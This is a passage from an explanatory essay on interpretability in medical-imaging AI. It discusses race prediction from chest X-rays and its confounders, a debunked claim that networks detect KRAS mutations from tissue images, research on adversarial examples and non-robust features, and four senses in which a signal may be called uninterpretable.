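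The researchers also tried to find the signal by removing parts of the image. When they removed the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still about 0.95. When they divided the images into nine squares, the networks usually did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. They filtered some images so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays, and the networks still did well. Covering the areas that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67.

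Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks were not using proxies for race, but their tests don't quite support this. The tests show that the listed factors are not enough by themselves to explain the result. A network could still combine them with others that nobody recorded, and the researchers concede that such a combination might explain part of the result. When they trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common across groups, its AUC fell to 0.75. The drop also suggests that networks use proxies, though balancing the data may have left fewer images to train on, which could explain it too.

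In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter showed that part of the answer lies in how hospitals take and process X-rays, because these technical settings affect the prediction. Even without a full description of the signal, correcting for the settings reduced *underdiagnosis bias*, the tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease more often in some groups of patients.

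The patient's position is one plausible example of such a factor. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which produces a different view from the standard one. If patients of different races have bedside X-rays at different rates, the view gives some information about race. Lang and colleagues found that the height of the collarbones, which depends on the view, affected their own classifier for race. The effect was the opposite of what the panel expected from hospitalisation rates, possibly because White patients made up a larger share of the bedside images in that dataset than of the standard ones.

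Brightness may carry another part of the signal. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) gave a model only the number of pixels at each level of grey, without their positions, and it could still predict race to some extent. Gichoya's test of average brightness could have missed such a signal, because two images can have the same average while one has far more very dark and very bright pixels.

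Programs have also started to suggest descriptions. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in ordinary language. The researchers applied it to images that a network had confidently classified as coming from White or Asian patients. The system found that the two sets differed in how normal the X-rays looked, and the researchers concluded that non-biological factors largely drive such predictions. But the network may not use the difference that the system found. To test whether it does, the researchers would have to change that feature in an image and see whether the prediction changes, as Lang and colleagues did.

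The signal can't come only from the habits of one hospital, because Gichoya's networks still had AUCs above 0.9 on chest X-rays from other institutions, but it could come from habits that many hospitals share. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks that predicted age and sex also worked at other institutions, while those that predicted race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The predictions of race seemed to depend on known factors that differ between groups of patients. For X-rays, researchers have explained some of the signal, but nobody has shown that the known factors account for an AUC of 0.97.

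### A mutation that the network could not see

In another case, inspection showed that a network lacked the ability researchers had claimed for it. Treatment for lung cancer depends on which genetic mutation drives the tumour. Specialists can't see the mutation under a microscope, so they send samples for molecular tests, which are slow and expensive. Articles in *Nature* and *Nature Medicine* had reported that networks could identify mutations from ordinary images of the tissue.

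A group led by Thomas Serre at Brown University doubted this, according to the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes*. They needed a test whose answers people could check without being able to do the task themselves. The researchers used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung tumours, then tested each cluster for a mutation in the gene KRAS. They trained a network on some of these clusters and used it to classify others on a slide. If the mutation changed how the cells looked, the network should have been able to learn the difference, but its classifications were guesses and often wrong.

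On ordinary slides, the network had relied on signs of inflammation, which is weakly associated with the mutation and has many other causes. It still labelled most slides correctly, but that is easy to do if the mutation is uncommon. KRAS mutations drive about 20% of lung cancers, so on a typical mix of patients, a program that always answered "no mutation" would be right about 80% of the time.

A more accurate heat map of the slides might have pointed to the inflamed tissue, but it could not have shown that the cells themselves carried no visible sign of the mutation. The researchers needed the laser and the molecular tests to show that. They also needed knowledge of both medicine and computing, and the group credits Sahar Shahamatdar, then a student in both, with connecting the two. The result applies to KRAS in these lung samples and does not mean that every superhuman result is false.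 The same group had earlier confirmed that a network could detect dying cells better and faster than people can.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the cases so far, the unexplained part of a signal might be something nobody has looked for in the right way. The strongest reason to think that some of it is beyond human perception comes from a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In the best-known example, a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people see no difference from the original.

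Ilyas and colleagues tested the prevailing assumption that such mistakes came from accidental quirks of the training images. They trained new networks on adversarial examples alone. For example, they altered a photograph of a cat until an existing network classified it as a dog, and then labelled it "dog", though it still looked like a cat to people. The new networks classified ordinary photographs well.

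A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels is on average 0.01 units brighter than normal in pictures of dogs and 0.01 units darker in pictures of cats, and each pixel varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. Judging by a single pixel, we could tell dogs from cats correctly only 54% of the time. But if the pixels vary independently, their total brightness gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

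Brightening each pixel in a cat picture by 0.02, too little for anyone to see, gives it the total brightness typical of a dog picture. If we give many pictures new labels at random and adjust their brightness to match, ear shape no longer predicts the label, but total brightness does. A network trained on these pictures will learn to use brightness. It will then recognise ordinary dogs, because their pixels are slightly brighter too.

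Ilyas and colleagues call such features *non-robust*, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. In a second experiment, they removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on the altered images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the features had been useful. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another because both have learned the same features from similar data.

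Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports that when the online journal *Distill* published replies from several research groups, even those who were sceptical at first could not refute the experiments and ended up replicating and extending them. Gabriel Goh proposed that there are at least two kinds of non-robust feature: *ensembles*, which combine many weak features into a useful one, and *containments*, which mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner thinks scientists might want to keep ensembles, which could be something like a texture we don't recognise. They would have no reason to keep a containment, because the robust feature inside it predicts the same things better.

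Other experiments suggest that people can perceive some of what networks respond to. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made altered images that could fool people who saw them only briefly. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked people to guess which label a computer would give to images that look like nonsense but that networks confidently label as objects. People did better than chance on most of the images.

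Buckner treats "non-robust" as meaning incomprehensible to people, but the two properties are different. In the simplified example, the brightness cue is fragile and invisible, yet a person can describe it in one sentence. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that networks use real patterns that people don't see, but not that people could never measure those patterns and put them into words.

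### Four meanings of "uninterpretable"

Researchers call a signal uninterpretable for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

The signal may be *invisible to people*. Buckner's example is the plumage of some birds, which looks dull to us but has strong contrasts for birds with an extra kind of colour receptor. Instruments can detect such signals for us. Nobody can see that one vesicle is a fraction of a pixel wider than another, but "glutamate has larger vesicles than GABA" is easy to understand once someone has measured them.

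People may also see the signal but have *no name for it yet*. Lang and colleagues found changes that were obvious in their animations, but the experts could neither describe them clearly nor explain them. This is weak evidence that the changes have no name, because another expert might recognise them. A system like the one in *RadDiff* can also propose many more descriptions than a panel has time for, though someone still has to test them.

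A signal may also consist of too many weak cues to state briefly. Suppose a network uses 100 independent cues, each of which would pick the right image from a pair 56% of the time. Together they would be right 92% of the time, but ten of them would be right only about 67% of the time. Researchers could name every cue correctly and still have no short explanation. The retina results fit this account, since each named feature is weak and the whole group recovers only part of the accuracy. But they would also fit if Delavari and colleagues had missed one strong feature. If further searches find only weak features, it becomes more likely that the signal consists of many weak cues.

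Finally, a signal may be an *artefact of the dataset*, like the eyeliner. It is often easy to describe once someone finds it, and seems mysterious only because people are looking for a medical explanation. Testing the network on data from elsewhere can expose the artefact, unless the new data has it too.

Buckner adds that the network itself could create artefacts, which he compares to lens flare in a photograph. The flare helps predict where the light was, but it is not an object in the scene. A feature that appears in many different kinds of network is less likely to be such an artefact. A better test would be to change the feature in the world and see whether the outcome it predicts changes too. For example, putting eyeliner on a patient would change the network's prediction, but not the patient's haemoglobin.
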